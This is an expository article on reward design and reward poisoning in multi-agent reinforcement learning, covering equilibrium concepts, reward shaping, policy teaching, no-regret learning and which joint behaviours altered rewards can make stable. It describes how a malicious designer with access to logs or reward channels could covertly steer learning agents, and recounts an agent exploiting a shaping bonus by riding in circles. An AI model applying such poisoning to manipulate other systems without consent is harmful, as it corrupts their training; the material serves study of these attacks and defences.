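# Reward Design and Reward Poisoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

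## Games between learning agents, and who can change their rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment, and each agent's reward depends on what the others do, as in road traffic, auctions and security patrols.

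Whoever sets the rewards in such a system strongly influences how the agents end up behaving. Reward design is the study of how to choose rewards so that self-interested agents settle on a particular joint behaviour, called the target behaviour. Reward poisoning means steering the agents in this way without their consent. The mathematics is nearly identical in both cases, so here a designer is anyone who chooses or alters the rewards, whatever the motive, and a poisoner is a designer who corrupts them without consent.

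### One agent

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from following it, and the Q function is the value of taking one particular action now and following the policy afterwards. In the notation of Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*:

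$$V^\pi(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V^\pi(s')$$

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s')$$

An optimal policy takes, in every state, an action with the highest Q value. An agent that does not know $P$ and $R$ has to estimate Q from experience. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates, and whenever action $a$ in state $s$ brings reward $r$ and leads to $s'$, it moves the entry for $(s,a)$ slightly towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. The reward $r$ is the only part of that update that reflects what anyone wanted the agent to do, so changing it often enough changes what the agent learns.

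### Several agents

The model for several agents is the Markov game. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimally Installing Strict Equilibria*, define it as a tuple $G = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, H)$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of joint actions, one action for each player. $P_h(s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state when the players choose joint action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$; $r_h(s,a)$ is a list of rewards, one per player; and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps. The players see the state, choose their actions, collect their own rewards and move to the next state, $H$ times over. With a finite horizon there is no need for a discount, and player $i$'s value from step $h$ onwards is the expected sum of what remains:

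$$V_{i,h}^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=h}^{H} r_{i,t} \,\Big|\, s_h = s\Big]$$

A Markov game with one state and $H = 1$ is a normal-form game, which is a table of payoffs. If two players' rewards always add up to zero, the game is zero-sum and a single matrix describes it.

When several agents learn together, an agent no longer has a fixed optimal policy, because its best policy depends on what the others do. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) point out in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that the environment therefore looks unstable to each agent. The same action in the same state can have different consequences later because another agent has changed its policy. Game theory replaces the optimal policy with an equilibrium, a joint behaviour that no agent can gain by abandoning on its own. The several types of equilibrium differ in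 what an agent may rely on when it considers deviating.

Write $u_i(a)$ for player $i$'s reward in a one-step game and $a_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone else. The most demanding version is the dominant strategy equilibrium, in which each player's action $a_i^*$ is best whatever the others do:

$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \quad \text{for all } a_i \text{ and all } a_{-i}$$

A Nash equilibrium asks only that each player's behaviour be best against what the others actually do. The players may randomise, but independently of one another, so that player $i$ has its own mixture $\pi_i$:

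$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge u_i(a_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for all } a_i$$

A correlated equilibrium drops the independence. Some device draws a joint action from a distribution $\pi$ and privately recommends to each player its own part. A traffic light is the usual illustration: each driver sees one colour and can infer something about the colour on the other road. The behaviour is stable if no player gains from a rule $\phi$ that swaps recommended actions for others:

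$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[u_i(a_i, a_{-i})] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[u_i(\phi(a_i), a_{-i})] \quad \text{for all } \phi$$

In a coarse correlated equilibrium the player has to decide before it sees the recommendation whether to follow it or to play some fixed action $a_i'$ instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[u_i(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})] \quad \text{for all } a_i'$$

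Every dominant strategy equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium. The last and loosest concept is useful in practice because many learning algorithms are no-regret, meaning that a learner's average shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight goes to zero. Wu (2024), in *Attacks and Defense on Normal-Form Games and Markov Games*, recalls the standard results that no-regret learners find an approximate Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but in general games they are guaranteed only an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

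These definitions extend to a Markov game when applied at every state and step, with Q values in place of $u_i$, which gives a Markov-perfect equilibrium. One could instead treat the whole Markov game as a single payoff table. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) rejects this approach because the table's equilibria can depend on what players commit to do in states that play never reaches, and because the table is too large to compute with.

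### The patrol game

A small example illustrates most of what follows. A guard can protect site A or site B, and an intruder can attack either one. These are the guard's payoffs, and the intruder's are their negatives.

| | Intruder hits A | Intruder hits B |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard at A** | 0 | −1 |
| **Guard at B** | −2 | 0 |

Losing A is twice as bad as losing B. No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the guard always stands at A, the intruder hits B, so the guard should move to B. The intruder should then hit A, and the guard should move back to A. Both players therefore have to randomise, and a player will do so only between actions that earn it the same expected reward.

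If the guard stands at A with probability $p$, a hit on A costs the guard $2(1-p)$ on average and a hit on B costs $p$. The intruder is indifferent when $2(1-p) = p$, which gives $p = 2/3$. If the intruder hits A with probability $q$, standing at A costs the guard $1-q$ on average and standing at B costs $2q$. These are equal when $q = 1/3$. The guard's expected payoff, the value of the game, is $-2/3$. There is no other equilibrium. If $p$ were above $2/3$, the intruder would strictly prefer B, and the guard would then do better by always standing at B, so $p$ would be 0. The same argument with A and B swapped rules out any $p$ below $2/3$.

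The intruder hits the more valuable site less often, because the guard is usually there. Each player's mixture depends on the other player's payoffs, because it is chosen to make the other player indifferent between the sites.

The Q function adds the value of future play to the immediate reward. Suppose the contest runs for two nights with the same reward table, but ends early if the intruder successfully hits A on the first night and leaves with the loot. The second night plays out as above, with value $-2/3$. On the first night, losing A therefore gives the guard a total of $-2$, while every other outcome gives its usual reward minus $2/3$. Solving this table in the same way puts the guard at A with probability $4/7$ and the intruder at A with probability $3/7$, for a total value of $-26/21$, or about $-1.24$. The agents should play differently on the two nights only because the transitions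 differ.

### Why rewards are the lever

A designer could therefore change the transitions too, but the literature concentrates on rewards because they are usually easier to change. McMahan and colleagues give the example of redirecting traffic, where changing the tolls on existing roads costs a government far less than rebuilding the road network. They therefore assume that the transitions are fixed and known to the designer. This assumption will not hold everywhere, and Wu and colleagues list the case where the designer can also change transitions as an open problem.

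Several kinds of parties may be able to change agents' rewards. The owner of a system sets the rewards of the agents it trains. A regulator sets tolls, taxes and subsidies. An opponent inside the game may be able to change what the other side stands to gain, as when a guard makes a site less worth attacking. Someone with access to the logs from which agents learn, or to the channel that delivers their rewards, can alter those rewards without any official role.

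Their motives vary as much. Wu's example of a benign designer uses the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which each player decides whether to volunteer for a cause that benefits everyone. In its equilibria without randomisation, some players free-ride, and the designer wants everyone to volunteer. Wu and colleagues add that a designer may want to make an unfair game fair, or give it an equilibrium simple enough for ordinary people to find. A malicious designer may want to favour one player or force a harmful joint action. In each case the designer incurs a penalty for departing from the original rewards and tries to minimise it, and Wu treats the benign and malicious problems as mathematically the same.

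How the designer can change the rewards makes a bigger difference. The designer's task is easiest when it can publish new ones. In the work of Wu and colleagues, the players receive the exact new payoff matrix and may solve it by any method, so the designer only has to make sure that every method leads to the target.

A designer who edits recorded data has less control. The agents learn from a fixed log of past play, and the designer changes rewards in the log before training starts. The learners never see the game itself, so they estimate it from the log, and a careful learner considers a range of games that are plausible given the data. The edit has to work for every game in that range. This rules out some targets because, as Wu and colleagues observe, the games in such a range generally cannot all share the same randomised Nash equilibrium.

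In Wu's protocol, the designer alters rewards while the agents play. Before each round it prepares a payoff table. The players then choose their actions, and each sees only its own payoff, not the table or the other players' actions. Where money is at stake, the designer can change payoffs through taxes and subsidies. In rock-paper-scissors, it makes up an outcome and tells each player whether it won, tied or lost. The designer's costs accrue during play and are highest in the early rounds, because the players have to discover the target by exploring.

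### Shaping and teaching

Adding rewards to an agent's environment was first developed as a training aid. The central result of that work concerns how to add them without changing what the agent ought to do. Extra reward for progress can speed up learning, but it can also backfire. In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) retells a case from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. In Klassen's toy version, each step loses the agent 1 point and a step in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back therefore yield a net gain of 1, so an agent that circles forever does better than one that collects the 100 points at the goal.

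The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Give every state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising it is, and add to each transition the bonus

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent now earns a bonus for moving to a better state and loses it by moving back. Over a whole run the potential terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, provided that discounting or a zero potential at the end removes the last term. Every policy's return from a given state shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that no other kind of added bonus has this guarantee. The chapter *Reward Shaping* notes that the converse depends on an assumption about the transitions, and that Porteus already had the basic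 transformation in 1975. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

Policy teaching has the opposite aim. Zhang and Parkes consider an interested party, such as a teacher with gold stars or a shop with discounts, who wants an agent to behave differently and can add an incentive $\Delta(s)$ to the agent's reward $R$ in each state. The agent then plans as if its reward were $R + \Delta$. Each incentive must lie between zero and a ceiling, and their expected total under the behaviour they induce may not exceed a budget. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives a linear program that finds the incentives if the party already knows the agent's own rewards and which policy it wants.

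If the party wants the policy that serves it best among those it can induce within its budget, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Zhang and Parkes prove this by recasting the NP-hard knapsack problem as a case of policy teaching, so any efficient method for policy teaching would also solve knapsack efficiently. In the recast problem, an agent walks past a row of items. Picking up an item lowers the agent's reward by the item's weight and gives the party the item's value, so the party has to offer an incentive that makes up for the weight. Choosing which incentives to offer within the budget is then the same as choosing what to pack in a bag of limited capacity. Zhang and Parkes also handle the case in which the party does not know the agent's rewards. The party guesses them, offers incentives that would work if the guess were right, and uses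 the agent's response to rule out wrong guesses. In their experiments, this took few rounds on problems with up to 20 states and 5 actions.

### What changes with more than one agent

Both lines of work rely on the single agent having an optimal policy. Devlin and Kudenko extended the shaping result to Markov games, proving that potential-based bonuses do not change the set of Nash equilibria, however many agents receive them. But a game can have many equilibria, and the theorem does not determine which one the learners reach.

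In their simulation, one agent chooses between a safe state worth 9 and a risky one, where the two agents earn 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 if they do not. The game has three equilibria in fixed actions, which are playing safe and the two ways of matching. Over 100 repetitions, pairs of plain Q-learners ended up matching 72 per cent of the time. With potentials that favoured coordination, the figure was 100 per cent. With potentials that favoured *mis*matching, it fell to 0, and the agents settled on the safe state, which is still an equilibrium. The agents settled on mismatching, and so on losing 10, only when they received a bonus for it that was not potential-based. Although this is one small game, it shows that a designer can either steer learners among the equilibria a game already has or change the rewards so that it has different ones.

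Multiple equilibria are a problem for a designer who wants the agents to reach a particular target. Even if the target is an equilibrium, the agents may settle on another one with quite different payoffs. Wu adds that some equilibria are hard for learners to compute and others need a coordinating signal that the learners may lack, so they may be unable to reach a target that is stable in theory.

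The other new feature is randomisation. A single agent always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but the patrol game has no deterministic equilibrium. Designers may even want randomisation. Wu and colleagues mention a planner who would like drivers to use all the roads, and a malicious designer who expects players to find a randomised equilibrium less suspicious than a fixed one. However, players have only a weak incentive to follow a randomised equilibrium. If the intruder hits A one time in three, the guard loses $2/3$ on average at A, at B, or under any mixture of the two, and so has no positive reason to stand at A exactly two-thirds of the time.

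## What it means for a joint behaviour to be stable

The patrol game has only one equilibrium, yet the guard loses nothing by deviating from it. A designer who wants a stable target therefore has to specify the kind of stability required. Equilibrium, strict equilibrium, unique equilibrium and dominant strategy equilibrium are easy to confuse, but they require different assumptions about the agents.

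### Equilibrium, strictness, uniqueness and dominance

A plain Nash equilibrium assumes that agents change strategy only if doing so raises their payoff. In the game below, each player chooses X or Y, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Y** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

At (X, X), a player who switches to Y alone still earns 1. Neither player gains by switching alone, so (X, X) is an equilibrium, but neither loses by it. If both happen to switch, they earn 2 each and have no reason to switch back.

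In a strict equilibrium, any agent that deviates alone does worse. Agents no longer have to break ties in the designer's favour, but they still have to expect the others not to deviate. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

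Hunting the stag together and hunting hares are both strict equilibria, because a hunter who switches alone loses 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. In a third equilibrium, each hunter goes for the stag with probability $3/4$. So even if a designer makes the target a strict equilibrium, the agents may settle on a different behaviour.

A unique equilibrium rules this out if the agents find an equilibrium, so Wu and colleagues, whose players may solve the game by any method, require uniqueness. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) shows with a parking example that uniqueness does not require dominance. Two drivers each either pay for parking or park illegally at one of three places on a loop. An inspector starts at a random place, walks round in a fixed direction and fines only the first offender, because the other then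 drives away. If both park illegally at the same place, each is equally likely to be fined. With a charge of 5 and a fine of 12, the expected payoffs, excluding the value of parking itself, are as follows.

| | Pay | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | −5, −5 | −5, −12 | −5, −12 | −5, −12 |
| **Place 1** | −12, −5 | −6, −6 | −8, −4 | −4, −8 |
| **Place 2** | −12, −5 | −4, −8 | −6, −6 | −8, −4 |
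| **Place 3** | −12, −5 | −8, −4 | −4, −8 | −6, −6 |

Paying is not a dominant strategy, because if the other driver parks illegally, the best reply is to park illegally one place further along the inspector's route, for an expected fine of 4. But the only equilibrium is for both drivers to pay. In every other cell they lose at least 12 between them, so under any play other than both always paying, at least one driver loses more than 5 on average. That driver could have limited the loss to 5 by always paying. The argument also covers randomised and coordinated play, so both paying is the only correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium.

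A dominant strategy equilibrium assumes the least about the agents, because no player needs to predict what the others will do. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns each player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual defection is therefore also strict and unique. These properties follow only if the dominance is strict. In the game with X and Y, Y is always a best response but sometimes only ties with X, and (X, X) is also an equilibrium. McMahan and colleagues criticise standard mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants, for accepting equilibria with such ties.

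Players might abandon even a strictly dominant action if an intermediary can punish deviators. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg point out that such an intermediary could sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, since both players prefer it to mutual defection. But no intermediary could get the two drivers to stop paying, because any alternative would leave one of them with less than they could guarantee themselves by paying.

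A unique Nash equilibrium need not be strict either, because it may be mixed, and mixed equilibria are never strict. As in the patrol game, players randomise only between actions that give them the same expected reward, so they can switch to any one of these actions without losing reward.

### The argument from predictability

McMahan and colleagues call strictness the ultimate goal for a game designer because it makes behaviour predictable. If the target is a strict equilibrium and a rational player believes everyone else will follow it, that player will follow it too, because any other policy would earn less. If the equilibrium were not strict, the player might switch to another policy that earns just as much.

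The argument depends mostly on what the player believes the others will do. In the stag hunt, it supports both strict equilibria equally well, because each hunter will go for whichever animal they expect the other to hunt, stag or hare. McMahan and colleagues answer that the designer can publish the game with a recommendation to play the target. The agents can efficiently verify that the target is a strict equilibrium, and McMahan and colleagues argue that playing it is then their only rational choice.

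The verification shows each agent that following the recommendation is best *if* the others follow it, but not that they will. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt the stag with probability $x$ expects $4x$ from joining in and 3 from chasing hares. If $x$ is below $3/4$, a rational hunter will ignore the recommendation even after verifying it. A public announcement may raise $x$ considerably, because every agent knows that the others have heard it too, but then the prediction that agents will follow depends on the announcement as well as on strictness.

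The designer can also reduce how much trust the target requires. Suppose the designer raises the payoff of a lone stag hunter from 0 to 2. Both equilibria remain strict, and the payoffs of successful cooperation do not change. Hunting the stag now earns $4x + 2(1-x)$, so a hunter prefers it when $x$ exceeds $1/2$. If the designer raises the lone hunter's payoff above 3, hunting the stag becomes strictly dominant and no longer requires trust.

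A covert poisoner can hardly publish a recommendation, because that would reveal that someone has chosen a target, so it has more reason to make the target unique or dominant. Wu and colleagues, largely the same researchers as McMahan and colleagues, took that route in their earlier paper. They require the target to be the only equilibrium but allow it to be mixed, in which case they give up strictness.

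### Agents who tolerate small losses

The predictability argument also assumes that agents respond to any loss, however small. McMahan and colleagues relax this by defining an $\epsilon$-rational player as one who is willing to play any policy $\pi_i'$ that comes within $\epsilon$ of the best response:

$$V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}} \ge \max_{\pi_i} V_i^{\pi_i,\,\pi_{-i}} - \epsilon$$

To hold such a player to the target $\pi$, the designer needs an $\epsilon$-strict equilibrium, in which every deviation costs the deviator more than $\epsilon$:

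$$V_i^{\pi} > V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}} + \epsilon$$

The range of possible rewards limits how large $\epsilon$ can be. If every reward lies between $-B$ and $B$, then in a one-step game with a fixed target action, the designer can at most assign a reward of $B$ to the target action and $-B$ to every other action. The largest gap is $2B$, so $\epsilon$ must be smaller than $2B$. In a Markov game with $H$ steps, the value of $\epsilon$ that McMahan and colleagues can guarantee is smaller by a factor of $H$.

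If players could deviate by randomising, no target would be $\epsilon$-strict. Suppose the target action beats some other action by $g$. A player who chooses the target with probability $1-\delta$ and the other action with probability $\delta$ loses only $\delta g$ on average, which is below $\epsilon$ for small enough $\delta$, whatever the rewards. McMahan and colleagues therefore consider only deviations that never play the target action. A player who deviates this way loses at least the full gap between the target and the next-best action.

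The definition works under this restriction, but a real agent need not respect it. With $B = 1$, a gap of 2 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, an $\epsilon$-rational player could deviate 5 per cent of the time. If ten players do so independently, all ten play the target together only about 60 per cent of the time. These deviations also weaken the incentives under a strict Nash equilibrium, which guarantees a loss only to a player who deviates while everyone else follows the target, whereas a strictly dominant action remains best however often the others deviate.

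For a correlated equilibrium, McMahan and colleagues similarly exclude deviations that ever play the recommended action. They can drop this restriction for a coarse correlated equilibrium if each player's recommendations carry some information about what the others will do. A player who opts out before seeing its recommendation loses this information whatever mixture of actions it plays, so its payoff cannot get arbitrarily close to what it would earn by following the recommendations.

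### Do learners get there?

Many learning agents repeat actions that have earned high rewards, without reasoning about one another's beliefs. The designer therefore also needs to know whether this process leads to the target joint behaviour.

The answer is simplest for strict dominance. Suppose that player $i$'s target action beats every alternative by at least $\delta$, whatever the others do. Each round in which the player does something else then adds at least $\delta$ to its regret, its total shortfall against the best fixed action. If $N_i^T$ is the number of such rounds out of $T$, and $R_i^T$ is the regret,

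$$N_i^T \le \frac{R_i^T}{\delta}$$

A player whose target action is strictly dominant by a margin of 0.5, and whose regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds, has deviated from that action at most 200 times. The average regret of a no-regret learner goes to zero by definition, so the share of rounds in which it deviates does too, wherever it starts. Wu makes the target strictly dominant for this reason.

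No-regret learners can also be certain to reach a target that is not dominant. *Sampling Equilibria* (2022) states how closely their average joint play approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium: after $T$ rounds, the error is at most the largest player's regret divided by $T$. If the game has only one such equilibrium, the average has to approach it. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that a fixed joint action $a^*$ is the only coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when there are positive weights $\gamma_i$ such that, for every other joint action $a$,

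$$\sum_i \gamma_i \big[u_i(a) - u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i})\big] < 0$$

The bracketed term is what player $i$ gains by playing $a_i$ instead of its target action, given the others' actions. If the players kept deviating from their target actions in a constant share of rounds, the weighted sum of these gains would be negative on average, and at least one player would regret not having always played its target action. In the parking game, weights of 1 are enough. When the drivers park illegally at different places, one gains 1 compared with paying, but the other loses 3.

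Without uniqueness, the no-regret guarantee is weak. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis et al., 2020) notes that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, even with two players. Simple learners also cannot be expected to find a Nash equilibrium in general. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that even centralised algorithms have no efficient way to compute one in every game, so neither do learning algorithms.

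Flokas and colleagues ask a narrower question: if learners start close to an equilibrium, will they converge to it? They study a widely used family of no-regret methods called follow the regularised leader. The learner keeps a score for each action, which is the total payoff the action would have earned so far. It then chooses the mixture with the highest expected score, minus a penalty that discourages it from putting all its weight on one action. With the most common penalty, based on entropy, the probability $x_a$ of action $a$ changes at the rate

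$$\dot{x}_a = x_a\,[v_a(x) - u(x)]$$

where $v_a(x)$ is the action's current payoff and $u(x)$ is the average payoff of the learner's current mixture. An action that does better than average gains probability.

An equilibrium is asymptotically stable if play that starts near it stays near it and converges to it. Flokas and colleagues prove that only strict Nash equilibria can be asymptotically stable, assuming a technical condition on equilibria that holds in almost all games. Earlier work had proved the converse, so under these dynamics an equilibrium is asymptotically stable if and only if it is strict.

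The proof follows the scores instead of the mixtures. As the learners run, a region of possible starting scores moves and changes shape, but its volume stays the same in every game. Adding a constant to all of a player's scores doesn't affect its choices. Apart from such constants, converging to an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability would shrink the region to a point, which is impossible because its volume is fixed. This argument doesn't rule out convergence to a pure equilibrium, because the learners can approach one while the differences between each player's scores grow without limit.

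The attraction of a strict equilibrium is only local. If both stag hunters start with the same probability $x$ of hunting the stag, the entropy-based dynamics give

$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(4x-3)$$

A probability that starts above $3/4$ rises to 1, and one that starts below $3/4$ falls to 0. This threshold equals the trust that a reasoning hunter needed. If a designer raises the lone hunter's payoff to 2, both values fall to $1/2$, so learners reach the target from more starting points.

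These theorems describe learners that adjust continuously and know what every action would have earned. Real agents typically see only the reward for the action they took. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) covers learners with partial information, whose experience is partly random. It therefore requires stability with arbitrarily high probability rather than certainty.

### Learning to randomise

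The patrol game shows what happens when the only equilibrium is mixed. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the guard and the intruder choose A. Under the entropy-based dynamics,

$$\dot{p} = p(1-p)(3q-1), \qquad \dot{q} = q(1-q)(2-3p)$$

At the equilibrium, $p = 2/3$ and $q = 1/3$, neither player changes strategy. If both start at $1/2$ instead, the intruder hits A often enough for the guard to shift towards it. Once $p$ passes $2/3$, the intruder turns to B, and once $q$ falls below $1/3$, the guard follows. The intruder then returns to A, and the cycle repeats.

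Differentiating shows that $p^2(1-p)\,q(1-q)^2$ stays constant, so the players move around a closed loop. On this loop, the guard's probability of standing at A swings between about 0.43 and 0.86 and never settles. The averages over a lap, however, exactly match the equilibrium. The log-odds $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$ changes at the rate $2 - 3p$ and returns to its starting value after each lap, so the average of $p$ must be $2/3$. By the same reasoning, the average of $q$ is $1/3$.

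The players had not learned the equilibrium, even though each chose each site about as often as it would in equilibrium. An intruder who knew where the guard was in its cycle could exploit it. When the guard stands at A with probability 0.43, it loses 1.14 on average from an attack on A, compared with $2/3$ in equilibrium.

This behaviour is typical. In two-player zero-sum games, no-regret learners are guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium only in their average mixtures, as the theorem in *Sampling Equilibria* states. Flokas and colleagues cite earlier proofs that when such a game has a fully mixed equilibrium, almost all paths circle it without getting closer. If the learners update in separate rounds instead of continuously, they drift away from it. *On the Impossibility of Convergence of Mixed Strategies with No Regret Learning* (2020) considers an opponent who already plays its equilibrium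 mixture, drawing a fresh action each round. The learner's mixture may still not settle, because the learner can respond to a chance run of one action as if it were a pattern to exploit.

Correct averages may therefore be enough for a designer with a mixed target if only total use over a long period matters, as when agents should use several resources equally, but they are not enough for a guard that has to be unpredictable every night. The theorem about averages also covers only two-player zero-sum games. Other games need some other special property to give the same guarantee, such as having only one coarse correlated equilibrium.

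Even in a zero-sum game, each player's average behaviour can match a Nash equilibrium when their joint behaviour does not. For example, if two rock-paper-scissors players always make the same move as each other, and play each move a third of the time, their individual averages are those of the Nash equilibrium, but their moves are perfectly coordinated instead of independent. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg show that this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, which contradicts the claim in *The Economics of no-regret Learning Algorithms* that the Nash and coarse correlated equilibria of two-player zero-sum games are the same. This cannot happen in the patrol game, because its mixed equilibrium is its only coarse correlated equilibrium. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg prove that a mixed equilibrium can be the only coarse correlated equilibrium only if exactly two players randomise, over two actions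 each, in a game of this cat-and-mouse type.

Flokas and colleagues prove that under entropy-like penalties, any set of behaviours that attracts all nearby play must contain at least one pure joint action, so aiming for a region around the mixture does not solve the problem either. A mixed target is therefore better suited to agents that receive the exact payoffs and compute the equilibrium, as in Wu and colleagues' work, though even these agents would lose nothing by deviating from it. For agents that learn by regularised no-regret methods, the designer can choose a pure target and make it strict. If the agents can receive private recommendations, the designer can also give them a strict incentive to follow certain randomised behaviours.

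## Which joint behaviours rewards can make stable

A designer installs a target behaviour by choosing rewards that make it an equilibrium of a given kind. If an ordinary equilibrium were enough, the designer could install any behaviour by giving every player a reward of zero whatever happens, because nobody could then gain by deviating. The usual definition of a correlated equilibrium, as in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* (2011), requires only that players have no incentive to ignore their recommendations. Constant rewards meet this requirement because players get the same reward whether or not they follow their recommendations.

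The designer can choose from fewer behaviours if the target must also be strict or unique. McMahan and colleagues identify which behaviours rewards can make strict in games with any number of players. Wu and colleagues identify which ones rewards can make the only Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game.

### Pure targets

Without recommendations, only pure targets can be strict. A mixture earns an average of what its actions earn, so whatever rewards the designer chooses, at least one of those actions does as well as the mixture.

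Rewards can make any pure joint action a strict equilibrium. The designer can give each player a reward of 1 for its target action and 0 for any other action, whatever the others do, which also makes each target action strictly dominant. In a zero-sum game the designer cannot reward both players at once, but it can get the same effect by transferring 1 from any player that leaves its target action to the other player.

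### Recommendations that carry information

Private recommendations get round the averaging argument because a player can learn something about the others from what it hears. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the probability that the device draws joint action $a$, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that player $i$ hears recommendation $j$. After hearing $j$, the player can work out how likely each combination of the others' actions is:

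$$\sigma_{ij}(a_{-i}) = \frac{\sigma(j, a_{-i})}{p_{ij}}$$

This is the player's belief after hearing $j$. McMahan and colleagues prove that rewards can make $\sigma$ a strict correlated equilibrium if and only if, for every player, any two actions the device ever recommends to that player lead to different beliefs.

To see why the beliefs must differ, take two recommended actions $j$ and $k$ and write $d(a_{-i}) = u_i(j,a_{-i}) - u_i(k,a_{-i})$ for the advantage of $j$ over $k$. A player that hears $j$ has to prefer $j$, and a player that hears $k$ has to prefer $k$:

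$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma_{ij}(a_{-i})\,d(a_{-i}) > 0, \qquad \sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma_{ik}(a_{-i})\,d(a_{-i}) < 0$$

If $\sigma_{ij} = \sigma_{ik}$, these are the same sum, which would have to be both positive and negative.

If the beliefs do differ, McMahan and colleagues can write down rewards that work. They treat each belief as a vector and divide it by its length:

$$u_i(j,a_{-i}) = \frac{\sigma_{ij}(a_{-i})}{\lVert \sigma_{ij} \rVert}, \qquad \lVert \sigma_{ij} \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma_{ij}(a_{-i})^2}$$

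Actions that the device never recommends pay zero. Action $j$ thus pays most in the situations that a player expects after hearing $j$. Following the recommendation earns $\lVert \sigma_{ij} \rVert$ on average, and switching to $k$ earns $\lVert \sigma_{ij} \rVert \cos\theta_{ijk}$, where $\theta_{ijk}$ is the angle between the two beliefs. A player that switches therefore loses

$$\lVert \sigma_{ij} \rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_{ijk})$$

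The probabilities in each belief add up to 1, so two different beliefs never point in the same direction. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore below 1, and the loss is positive.

The rewards may not work without the division by length. Suppose a player who hears $j$ thinks the other player is at A with probability 0.6 and at B with probability 0.4, but would be certain of A after hearing $k$. If the designer used the raw probabilities as rewards, following $j$ would earn $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$, and switching to $k$ would earn more, 0.6. With the division, following $j$ earns about 0.72 and switching still earns 0.6.

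### Two patrols

Suppose two patrols on the same side have to cover sites A and B. A dispatcher tosses a fair coin to send them to either (A, B) or (B, A). A patrol sent to A knows that its colleague is at B, and vice versa. As vectors, these beliefs are $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Each has length 1, and they are at right angles, so the gap is 1. The construction gives each patrol a reward of 1 if they are at different sites and 0 if they are at the same one.

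Now suppose that each patrol tosses its own coin. Each patrol still visits each site half the time, but whether its coin sends it to A or B, it believes the other patrol is equally likely to be at either site. So no rewards can give the patrols a strict incentive to follow their coins.

Most behaviours lie between these two cases. Suppose the dispatcher sends the patrols to different sites with probability $c$ and to the same site otherwise, choosing the sites at random. The beliefs are then $(1-c,\,c)$ and $(c,\,1-c)$, and the construction gives a gap of

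$$\frac{(2c-1)^2}{\sqrt{c^2+(1-c)^2}}$$

This is often much smaller than it could be. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $d$ lies between $-1$ and 1, and subtracting the second of the two inequalities above from the first shows that no rewards can give both recommendations a margin of $g$ unless

$$2g \le \sum_{a_{-i}} \lvert \sigma_{ij}(a_{-i}) - \sigma_{ik}(a_{-i}) \rvert$$

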